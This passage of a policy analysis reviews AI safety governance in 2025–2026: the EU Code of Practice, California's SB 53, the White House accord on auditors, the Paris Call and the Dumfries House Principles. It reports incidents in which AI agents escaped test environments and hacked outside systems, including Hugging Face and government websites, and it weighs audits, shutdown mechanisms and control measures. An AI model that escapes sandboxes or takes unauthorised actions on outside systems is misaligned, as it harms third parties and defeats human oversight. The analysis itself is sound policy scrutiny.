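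Formally, civil society had a far better position than at any summit, because its groups received drafts and had time to object before the text was final. But the Commission also invited model developers, as the companies that would have to follow the Code, to separate workshops with the experts writing it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process in protest because it considered industry's influence excessive.

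The workshops with companies made practical sense, because only the developers know in detail how they test their models, and a code they cannot follow is useless. But the drafters could have held comparable workshops with civil society groups, or published full records of the ones with companies.

One change between the drafts was a clear loss for civil society. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory must assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies need only consider. The final Code has four compulsory categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more freedom to conclude that none exist.

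Independent safety researchers had more success with the final Code. It generally requires outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, except when a model is similar to one known to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. California's legislators had removed a comparable requirement from their bill.

Unlike the California committee, the Code's drafters did not identify whose objections led to each change. Comparing the drafts with what each side wanted doesn't prove that lobbying caused the result. For example, the drafters might have dropped discrimination because other EU laws already cover it.

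### Did the laws change what companies do?

California's legislators acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing frameworks, but complained that the reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks months or years before the law, so it was not the reason they adopted them. Most of the companies that signed the EU's Code also had frameworks already.

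SB 53 is strictest with the companies that were already doing the most on safety. The companies without frameworks would be a better test of the law, but it may not apply to them. Several of the Seoul signatories that never published a framework are smaller or foreign developers, which may fall below the law's thresholds for computing power or revenue.

The new duties in California's law are more likely to have changed what companies do. No pledge had required companies to send the state regular reports on internal use of their models, and few companies had promised an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates. But outsiders can't observe whether companies meet these duties. The first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027, and they will not name companies.

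In the EU, the summary of training content is a clearer test of the law's effect, because none of the main pledges included one. If companies that had kept this information secret began to publish it after August 2025, the Act would be the obvious reason. It is too early to judge the safety duties by their results, because the power to enforce them with fines is only a few months old.

The investigation of OpenAI is still the best evidence that law makes a difference. But the attorney general could already issue subpoenas and sue over misleading statements before SB 53, so the case mainly shows the value of a public authority with investigative powers, the regulatory backstop that the chemical industry's scheme lacked. It shows little about whether SB 53 itself, which was in its seventh month when the models escaped, made OpenAI more careful.

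### The case against binding rules

Critics of regulation argue that legislators can't keep up with AI, and SB 53 gives them some support. It defines frontier models by the computing used to train them, but the committee recognised in its analysis that a dangerous model may need less computing as training becomes more efficient. An amendment that made the bill more acceptable to its opponents removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. The state's Department of Technology can now only recommend changes each year, and legislators must pass another law to adopt them, which makes the law slower to correct.

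Companies can revise their policies faster than legislators can change laws, but they have often used that freedom to loosen commitments. California legislators also moved fairly quickly, introducing several bills on 7 December 2026, less than five months after the attack on Hugging Face. These included bills on independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). In *RTFB* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, endorsed one of the bills, AB 1, as bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been". None of these bills is law yet, and a federal proposal could override state rules of this kind.

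In his veto message, Newsom made the related argument that strict standards for large models could curtail innovation without covering smaller models that turn out to be just as dangerous. SB 53 mostly avoids burdening small companies, since its main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and a large company that already publishes a framework has little more to write. A stricter law that required audits and outside evaluations could favor the biggest companies, which can most easily afford them. This is why OpenAI's call for stronger rules made some people suspicious.

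A more serious objection is that companies may comply only on paper. California's committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A developer could therefore satisfy much of SB 53 by publishing a vague framework and following it perfectly. The chemical industry's certification scheme had the same flaw.

SB 53 may even encourage vagueness. Because a company can be fined for breaking its framework, each precise sentence adds legal risk, and the safest wording is that the company "may consider" a safeguard. There is no direct evidence that the law has weakened any company's framework. Anthropic gave competition, not California's law, as its main reason for dropping the promise to pause, and OpenAI's ambiguous phrase predates the dispute about it. But the incentive exists, and only minimum standards for the content of frameworks would remove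 it. The EU's Code contains some, which is one advantage it has over a rule that only enforces whatever a company has written.

Enforcement is the other weak point. In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and a fine of $1 million is trivial for a leading developer. The EU's fines could hurt, but the Commission needs skilled staff who can challenge a company's own tests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a group of experts for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as an attempt to trust companies to design their own safety practices while the state verifies their claims. It similarly recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that it hears about serious incidents. Without these, the state can do little to verify what companies claim.

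Most of these objections are arguments for better rules. Vague duties, self-assessment and weak sanctions are also common faults of pledges, and SB 53 has them largely because legislators stayed close to what companies had already agreed to do. Slow revision, however, is a drawback of law itself. The EU has tried to reduce it by putting the technical detail in a code that it can update without amending the Act.

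### Were the pledges drafts for the laws?

California offers fairly strong evidence that voluntary pledges can serve as drafts for law. Legislators knew that a framework with thresholds was workable because a dozen companies had written one. They cited the practice in SB 53 itself, and the topics that the law requires a framework to cover closely follow those in the Seoul commitments. If legislators had started from scratch in 2023, they might have required tests that were obsolete by the time the law took effect. Ziosi notes that SB 53 has since inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three states as having enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

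But the companies' own policies probably mattered more than the summits. Anthropic published its framework eight months before Seoul, and California's legislators were already working on SB 1047 when the companies signed there. SB 53 also drew on the advice of experts whom Newsom consulted after the veto. Wiener expanded the bill to follow their recommendations, as *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced in July 2025. According to the committee's analysis, those experts drew a lesson from tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about lung cancer. That argument for compelling disclosure did not come from voluntary commitments.

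In Europe, legislation was under way before the pledges. The European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of foundation models in June 2023, a month before the first White House commitments, and negotiators agreed on the Act that December. The Seoul commitments came too late to shape the Act, but they could have shaped the Code, whose safety chapter is built around the kind of framework that companies promised in Seoul.

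California's experience also casts some doubt on the fear that pledges make laws less likely. Companies had made two rounds of pledges by the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objections were to the bill's design. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors must be enforceable, and he signed a law a year later.

The voluntary pledges may have limited the legislation. When legislators copy an existing practice, they start from a version that leaves out whatever the companies that invented it were unwilling to do. The main elements of SB 53 that companies had already accepted survived almost intact, but independent audits, which few companies had promised, were dropped.

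## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump that gives outside auditors a central role. California's legislators had cut independent audits from SB 53, which the governor signed a year earlier. Earlier pledges had mostly let each company decide whether outsiders would check its controls. Under the accord, every signatory should have an outside auditor check its controls, but the company picks the auditor and nobody has to publish the results.

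### What the six companies signed

Trump released the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new official term for AI. Its other title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It calls for four "layers" of controls and audits, most of which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes in full:

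| Layer | What the company should do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and make sure they don't hack outside systems | How much danger is too much, and what the company does then |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
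| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | How much access the auditor gets, how often it reports, and to whom besides the board |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three and ensure that the company fixes problems | Whether anyone outside the company learns of them |

According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the companies wrote that developers "should" establish these layers. Some coverage made the accord sound stricter, such as webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which says the document "mandates" them. In the accord's last sentence, the signatories go further than "should" and say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company would therefore break its word if it never hired an auditor,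 but not if it hired one for a superficial review.

The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. A developer that set itself a lax standard and met it would probably pass. Certification in the chemical industry worked in much the same way and had no measurable effect on emissions.

The board committee may be less independent than it sounds. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so directors who opposed him on safety could lose their seats. The companies wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but all the reports stay inside the company.

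Amazon and Microsoft signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, but not this accord. No developer from outside the United States signed it. Nvidia signed it, although it mainly sells the chips on which other companies train their models.

### The incidents behind the accord

Three of the six signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July was the best known. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. In late September, OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development*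 (2026). The first layer's clause about hacking evidently responds to these cases.

The companies' reactions give some support to people who trust them to restrain themselves. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension makes it harder to find out how an agent behaves on the web. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

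Other evidence, much of it about OpenAI, casts doubt on self-restraint. On the day of the signing, the company presented products designed to act more independently, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary of that report, company emails show executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

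The companies did restrain themselves, but only after the damage was done. Embarrassing incidents seem to have prompted Anthropic's suspension and Altman's delay, and I know of no earlier pledge that required either. Each company can reverse its decision at any time. The companies deserve more credit for their disclosures, since the law did not clearly require all of them. However, Hugging Face had detected the July attack itself, and OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet.

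Companies also had a political reason to sign. In May 2026, people at leading developers said they were cooperating with the White House to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The following month, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. An earlier version had allowed 90 days for this voluntary review, and the final one allowed 30, which Politico called the industry's "latest victory" over heavier oversight, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

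This looks much like the model of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in which firms volunteer just enough to keep stricter rules away. If the model is right, firms should make only modest commitments when the threat of regulation is weak. The threat was not very strong by September. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

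### Five deadlines

The companies set no dates in September. On 3 December they met the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force on AI, and agreed to a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets it out from a White House statement:

| What each company will do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model safety team | 31 December 2026 |
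| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Because the accord sets dates, it is easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023, which had none. But most of these steps are easy. A company can meet the third by announcing a plan, and it can miss the last without breaking its word, since it promised only to "aim" for a meeting. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

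The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors would check. This could make sense if the auditors helped write the standards, but they would then be judging their own work. The Chinese report *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (凤凰网, 2026) says that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor.

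No deadline had passed when the timetable came out, so there was no compliance to report. Outsiders may struggle to judge compliance even in February, because companies have to announce only the roadmap. A company could hire an auditor, form a team and write its standards without telling the public who the auditor is or what the standards contain.

Compliance also would not prove that the accord had changed much. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, and several signatories have had internal safety teams for years. They resemble Larch, the invented company that got full marks for tests it was already doing. xAI, Meta and Nvidia will provide better evidence because they have had less outside scrutiny of this kind. If xAI's parent company, SpaceX, gives an auditor real access to its models, the accord will be the most likely reason.

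### Is anyone in charge of enforcement?

Reporters disagree about how firm the deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan writes, more accurately, that the pledges remain voluntary.

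The task force is the closest thing the accord has to an enforcer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and helps run a working group on the accord. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline.

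Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the force's leaders warned companies against late reports and inadequate fixes and said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". One of the vice chairs is building a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks and other problems. But the leaders didn't explain what "not tolerated" would mean, and the first official meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

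I think this pressure could have some effect. The same administration had forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models in June, so companies know that it can hurt them. But a threat of this kind depends on the mood of a few officials. A company can't tell in advance which failures officials will punish, and they may overlook a serious one at a company they like.

### What a credible audit would need

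An audit needs a standard that the audited company did not write. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards, so a common standard may emerge that auditors could use to compare companies, though the industry would still have written it. Nuclear operators also inspect plants against industry standards, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant if those standards prove too lenient.

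Auditors would also need to inspect a company's test environments, read the records of what its agents did, talk to staff without a manager in the room, and examine models that the company uses internally and may never release. Someone who examined only the models that OpenAI sells would have learned nothing about the weak sandbox or the missed warnings behind the attack on Hugging Face.

The accord lets a company choose between an "auditor" and an "evaluator", whose jobs can be quite different. An evaluator typically tests a model, for instance to see whether it can help someone make a weapon. An auditor checks whether the company's controls work, including whether staff follow the procedures and whether anyone acts on a bad result. The accord calls for this check of controls. A company could hire a model-testing firm, give it access to a model for a week, and claim to have met the deadline,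 but its board would learn little about the controls.

An auditor also has a financial incentive to be lenient if its client can replace it. Accountants who audit company finances have the same conflict of interest, but they face professional rules, a regulator and lawsuits from investors. AI auditors so far have few such checks. A common fund supervised by independent experts, which the Brennan Center proposed for the election accord, would make auditors less dependent on any one company. An insurer could do something similar by choosing the auditor itself.

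Developers replace their leading models often, so it would make sense to audit each developer at fixed intervals and to examine each major model before release.

Finally, someone outside the company has to learn the result. Under the accord, the findings go only to a committee of the board, and the board is responsible for the company's commercial success as well as its safety. There is a fair case for keeping full reports confidential, because they would contain trade secrets and details useful to attackers. Companies could still publish the auditor's name, the scope of the work, any access they refused, and the overall conclusion, and could send serious findings to a public authority. The nuclear industry also keeps its grades secret, but it shows them to rival chief executives and an insurer, who act on them.

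Developers may struggle to find enough qualified auditors. The EU's code of practice excuses companies that can't find a suitable evaluator, which suggests that its drafters expected a shortage. Six large developers now have less than a month to hire auditors, and they will probably turn to organisations they already know.

### How a broken promise could end in court

California is already suing OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law, partly over allegedly misleading safety claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can similarly act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and was important enough to affect the consumer's decisions.

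The agency has long used this power against companies that promised to keep data safe and didn't. *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (Messieh, 2024) examines FTC cases over unfair or deceptive security practices. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls when the auditor had found serious faults. It would be much harder to apply to the accord itself, because words such as "robust" are too vague to prove false and the FTC would have to show that customers relied on a document that companies signed with the president.

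The FTC usually responds to a first offence with an order instead of a fine, and the company pays penalties if it later breaks that order. In data security cases, these orders have often required outside assessments every two years for up to 20 years. The FTC could similarly require audits of a company that lied about a voluntary one.

In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, in an inquiry begun that summer into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The inquiry predates the accord, so it can't be an attempt to enforce it, but investigators can compare what the companies said with what they did. It is unclear whether the White House wants the agency to do this. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice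 Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noticed, not the FTC.

Private plaintiffs can also sue without relying on the accord. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. They rely on a California statute against unauthorised access to computers, and argue that OpenAI can't escape liability on the grounds that its agents acted on their own. In a negligence case, though, the accord could help a plaintiff show what careful developers do. For example, if five signatories had proper audits and the sixth did not, the sixth company's lawyers would have to explain the lack of one.

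Investors can also sue if a company misleads them about something important. Google, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies, and Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Once a company tells investors that outsiders audit its safety controls, that statement has legal consequences that the accord lacks.

All these routes punish false statements or actual harm, but none forces a company to make a strong promise. Like SB 53, they may encourage vague wording. A board that fears lawsuits could also be reluctant to ask its auditor for a frank written report, because a plaintiff might later obtain it.

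### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The accord contains no shared limit, such as a maximum size for training runs or a minimum period of testing before release. Each company could carry out all four layers alone. The omission is striking because several signatories had publicly supported slowing frontier development. Competition law is probably part of the explanation.

American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Meeting to compare test methods or write technical standards is usually lawful. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, because customers get less than they would under competition. Good intentions may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's defence that it had forbidden its engineers to compete on price because cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Court held that antitrust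 law rests on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and that competitors can't defend themselves by arguing that their market is an exception.

AI developers had a warning of the antitrust risk on 18 September 2026, 11 days before the signing, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Similar public statements by several chief executives are weak evidence of an agreement. But successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and with so many subscribers even a weak claim is worth worrying about. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, may not have helped the developers' defence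 when he told reporters at the White House that they were "moving together as one".

Trump's signature doesn't remove the antitrust risk. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend a scheme to raise prices by showing that officials had known about it and gone along. Companies need an exemption in law, or at least some assurance that the authorities won't sue. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

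Altman was right about most of what the accord covers. Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from hiring an auditor, publishing the results or delaying its own model. It is a real obstacle only when companies agree with each other to hold back, which is the commitment that competition makes hardest to keep alone. Unlike a pledge, a binding rule avoids this obstacle. If a statute requires every developer to test for two months before release, companies that comply have not conspired with anyone.

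### A path to self-regulation, or only a start

The case for the accord is that it was reached quickly, covers most of the leading American developers, and includes outside audits. Londono of the Cato Institute called it "in many ways a positive step". The companies can also revise it as they learn how to audit a frontier developer well, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Critics answer that audits do little about the reasons companies take risks. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, in remarks that Duball quotes, that the only way to reduce the harm is through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. Pascal overstates the point, since better internal controls could surely prevent some accidents, but the concern about the race is a strong one. If an auditor tells a board that its controls are too weak for the next model, the board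 still has to decide whether to delay while its rivals carry on, and the accord does not help with that decision.

The people who made the accord describe its purpose differently. Amodei called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as treating the job as done. The text is consistent with both views, because the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

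I think Amodei's reading is better. The external audit is the accord's best feature, and the accord could be valuable as a trial of audits whatever Congress does. But as a permanent substitute for law, it has the faults that ruined earlier schemes, because companies set the standard, choose who checks them and keep the findings.

### The bills before Congress

The accord has not stopped legislators from proposing stricter rules, and some signatories have asked for rules themselves. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), arguing that much of the material for one already existed, including developers' voluntary commitments to the White House. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that the company wanted "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build on recent and pending state laws. At the same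 time, two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, were circulating a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act.

This produced little before the signing. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles a House task force had worked out earlier, and that consensus was "elusive". Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

By early December there were three major proposals, none of them law, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

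| Proposal | Main feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Creates the regulator but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm others |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a compulsory version of the accord. Its evaluators would work for the government, so a company could not choose or dismiss them. Its liability rule would cover cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim had no contract with the developer. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would avoid the antitrust problem. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it has only one Republican backer.

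LaCasse notes that Democrats will control the next Congress, and outsiders are already lobbying it. Bill Gates, for example, has published an open letter calling for a separate AI regulator and mandatory safety disclosures. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Even without a new law, a committee could summon the auditors the six companies have promised to hire by 31 December and ask what they were allowed to see.

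## The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles of late 2026

Two more pledges followed the White House accord within ten weeks, and groups outside industry had a visible part in both. On 9 November 2026, four research and policy groups signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside governments and AI companies. On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises discussions of international affairs, published ten principles on AI after talks that King Charles III had started. The Paris Call is much more specific, but no one is responsible for checking on the companies under either pledge.

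### Who signed in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, 21 months after the Paris summit of 2025. Around 50 people joined the discussions, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The first list of signatories comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026):

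| Group | Signatories on 9 November |
|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |

The declaration stayed open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch list left out Sakana AI and all four civil society groups without explanation.

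The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, so the United States' absence was deliberate. Only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Several of the other signatories don't compete to build the most advanced models. Synthesia, for example, makes AI-generated video, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models.

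LawZero is the safety organisation of Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. SaferAI is a non-profit whose researchers scored the safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. Ifri is a French foreign policy institute, and AI Safety Connect holds events on AI safety for diplomats and experts. All four are well placed to judge a text about dangerous models. None is a trade union, consumer body or human rights group, so the Call did little for the kinds of organisation that had complained of exclusion since 2023.

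### What the Paris signatories promised

Some of the promises come from companies, some from governments and some from everyone who signed:

| Subject | Who promised | The promise | What would clearly break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers | Mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down models within their control, including in training and internal use | Having no such mechanism |
| Outside testing | Developers | To support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Very little |
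| Disclosure | Developers | To disclose what models can do, their limitations and known risks | Never disclosing them |
| Incident alerts | Everyone | To share information and work on early warning | Very little |
| Test results | Everyone | To publish findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format, and create a public repository | Never creating the repository |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | To offer secure and confidential channels for raising concerns | Offering no channel |

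The shutdown promise is the firmest. It covers training and internal use, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Both companies signed the Call. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required a similar ability. But developers promised only to have the mechanism and didn't say when they would use it, so a company could keep the promise without ever using it. The mechanism also depends on someone noticing the problem, which OpenAI was slow to do in July.

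The words "within their control" exclude most copies of open-weight models, because a developer can't shut down a model that other people are running on their own computers. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove an open-weight model's safeguards, for example through abliteration, which alters the model's weights so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

The promise on outside testing is much weaker than it first appears. It is subject to the proportionality condition, and it commits developers to supporting evaluators only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a government institute test its models can carry on as before, and one that allows no outside testing can argue that this is its existing practice.

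Elsewhere in the declaration, the signatories went further and committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This is better than the White House accord, in which companies write the standards, but it has force only where an authority has set a standard. The EU has begun to do so, but Britain has no law that makes testing compulsory.

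The signatories define incidents broadly. They want timely information on serious cyber incidents, losses of control and "material precursor signals of serious harm", which should include near-misses. California's SB 53 mostly leaves those out. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing such information, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. If OpenAI had said nothing about a similar attack in December, it would have acted against the spirit of the Call without clearly breaching it. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice cover fewer incidents or fewer companies, but they set reporting deadlines in days.

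### CeSIA's objection

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), an independent non-profit in Paris that advises governments and does technical research, complained that the Call is too weak, Stanciuc reports. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, meaning a level of danger at which every developer would have to stop.

CeSIA had explained why this matters before the Call existed, in an appeal for funding on Manifund, a website where donors support research projects. Leading developers set different thresholds. CeSIA gives the example of a threshold for the acceleration of AI research, which OpenAI sets at five times and Anthropic at two. By those figures, a model that made AI research three times as fast would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, and both companies could truthfully say they had followed their policies.

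There are reasons to leave limits out. Nobody can measure such an acceleration precisely, and Anthropic has said that its tests no longer show clearly whether a model has crossed some thresholds. Several of the ten companies might also have refused to sign the Call if it had included a strict limit. And the signatories committed to build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, and that framework could include limits later.

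Still, CeSIA's argument is stronger. The Seoul commitments of 2024 already let companies choose their own thresholds, and by mid-2026 four leading developers had weakened or voided their promises to pause. Governments can also set a shared limit with little of the antitrust risk that competing companies would face. The six governments in Paris could at least have named the dangers they intended to set limits for.

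### How the Dumfries House Principles came about

In September 2026 the King invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a Scottish estate and the headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. The aim was to find out whether they could agree on a set of principles. Confidential talks followed, and the results were made public at a Buckingham Palace reception less than three months later.

Accounts of who wrote the text differ slightly. LaCasse writes that the Ditchley Foundation drafted it, but in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the foundation describes its role as facilitating the discussions. It had some experience of this, having helped to organise a meeting with Chinese participants before the Bletchley summit.

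The foundation says that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other large technology companies contributed, and that the reception brought them together with "leading voices from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy". The announcement names no civil society group, and it isn't clear whether the civil society guests had helped write the principles or only attended the reception.

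It is also uncertain whether anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but the foundation lists only contributors. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said the company welcomed the principles, which does not commit it to following them.

### What the principles cover

The ten principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress that should serve people and the environment. They call for prudence at the frontier, human accountability, new opportunities in work and education, and fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. Developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", and humans are to stay in control. People should also remain responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out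 principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

Almost any company could claim to follow the principles already. "Prudence at the frontier" might mean a six-month delay or an extra meeting. The foundation says the principles offer values against which people can judge their choices when new dilemmas come up, and do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

By that modest standard, the principles may be useful. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) confirms that they carry no penalties, but notes that people could later quote them back at the companies. A second document could well start with the work that John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, described at the launch. He said engineers now had to put the principles into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and by testing and monitoring the system.

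### The five questions

| Question | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the companies promise? | A shutdown mechanism and disclosure, plus heavily qualified support for outside testing | To follow broad values |
| Who checks? | National authorities where they have set standards, and otherwise nobody in particular | Nobody the foundation has named |
| What follows a breach? | Bad press, unless a national law also applies | Bad press |
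| Who stays outside? | The United States, China, Google and Meta, among others | Unclear without a list of signatories |
| Did practice change? | Too early to say | Too early to say |

The two pledges make opposite trade-offs between specificity and company participation. Google and Nvidia contributed to the vague Dumfries House Principles but stayed out of the more specific Paris Call. That would be expected if companies join more readily when a pledge requires less of them, although either company may have had other reasons.

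Breadth also has a drawback. In the experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, shallow industry-wide promises caused most of the drop in support for regulation. Newspapers called the principles the King's "Machina Carta", after the Magna Carta of 1215, and ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) presented them as a way to prevent "existential risks". Readers of such headlines could easily conclude that somebody had dealt with the problem.

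In a year, the Paris Call will be easier to assess than the Dumfries House Principles. Anyone will be able to check whether the public repository of test results exists and what it contains. To judge whether the shutdown promise changed anything, outsiders would need to know which companies had a shutdown mechanism before November 2026, and the signatories did not have to disclose this.

### What did the groups outside industry change?

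There is no public evidence that a civil society group changed any sentence in either text. Neither set of organisers published drafts, proposals or a record of what they rejected, so outsiders can't compare drafts as they could with the EU's code of practice.

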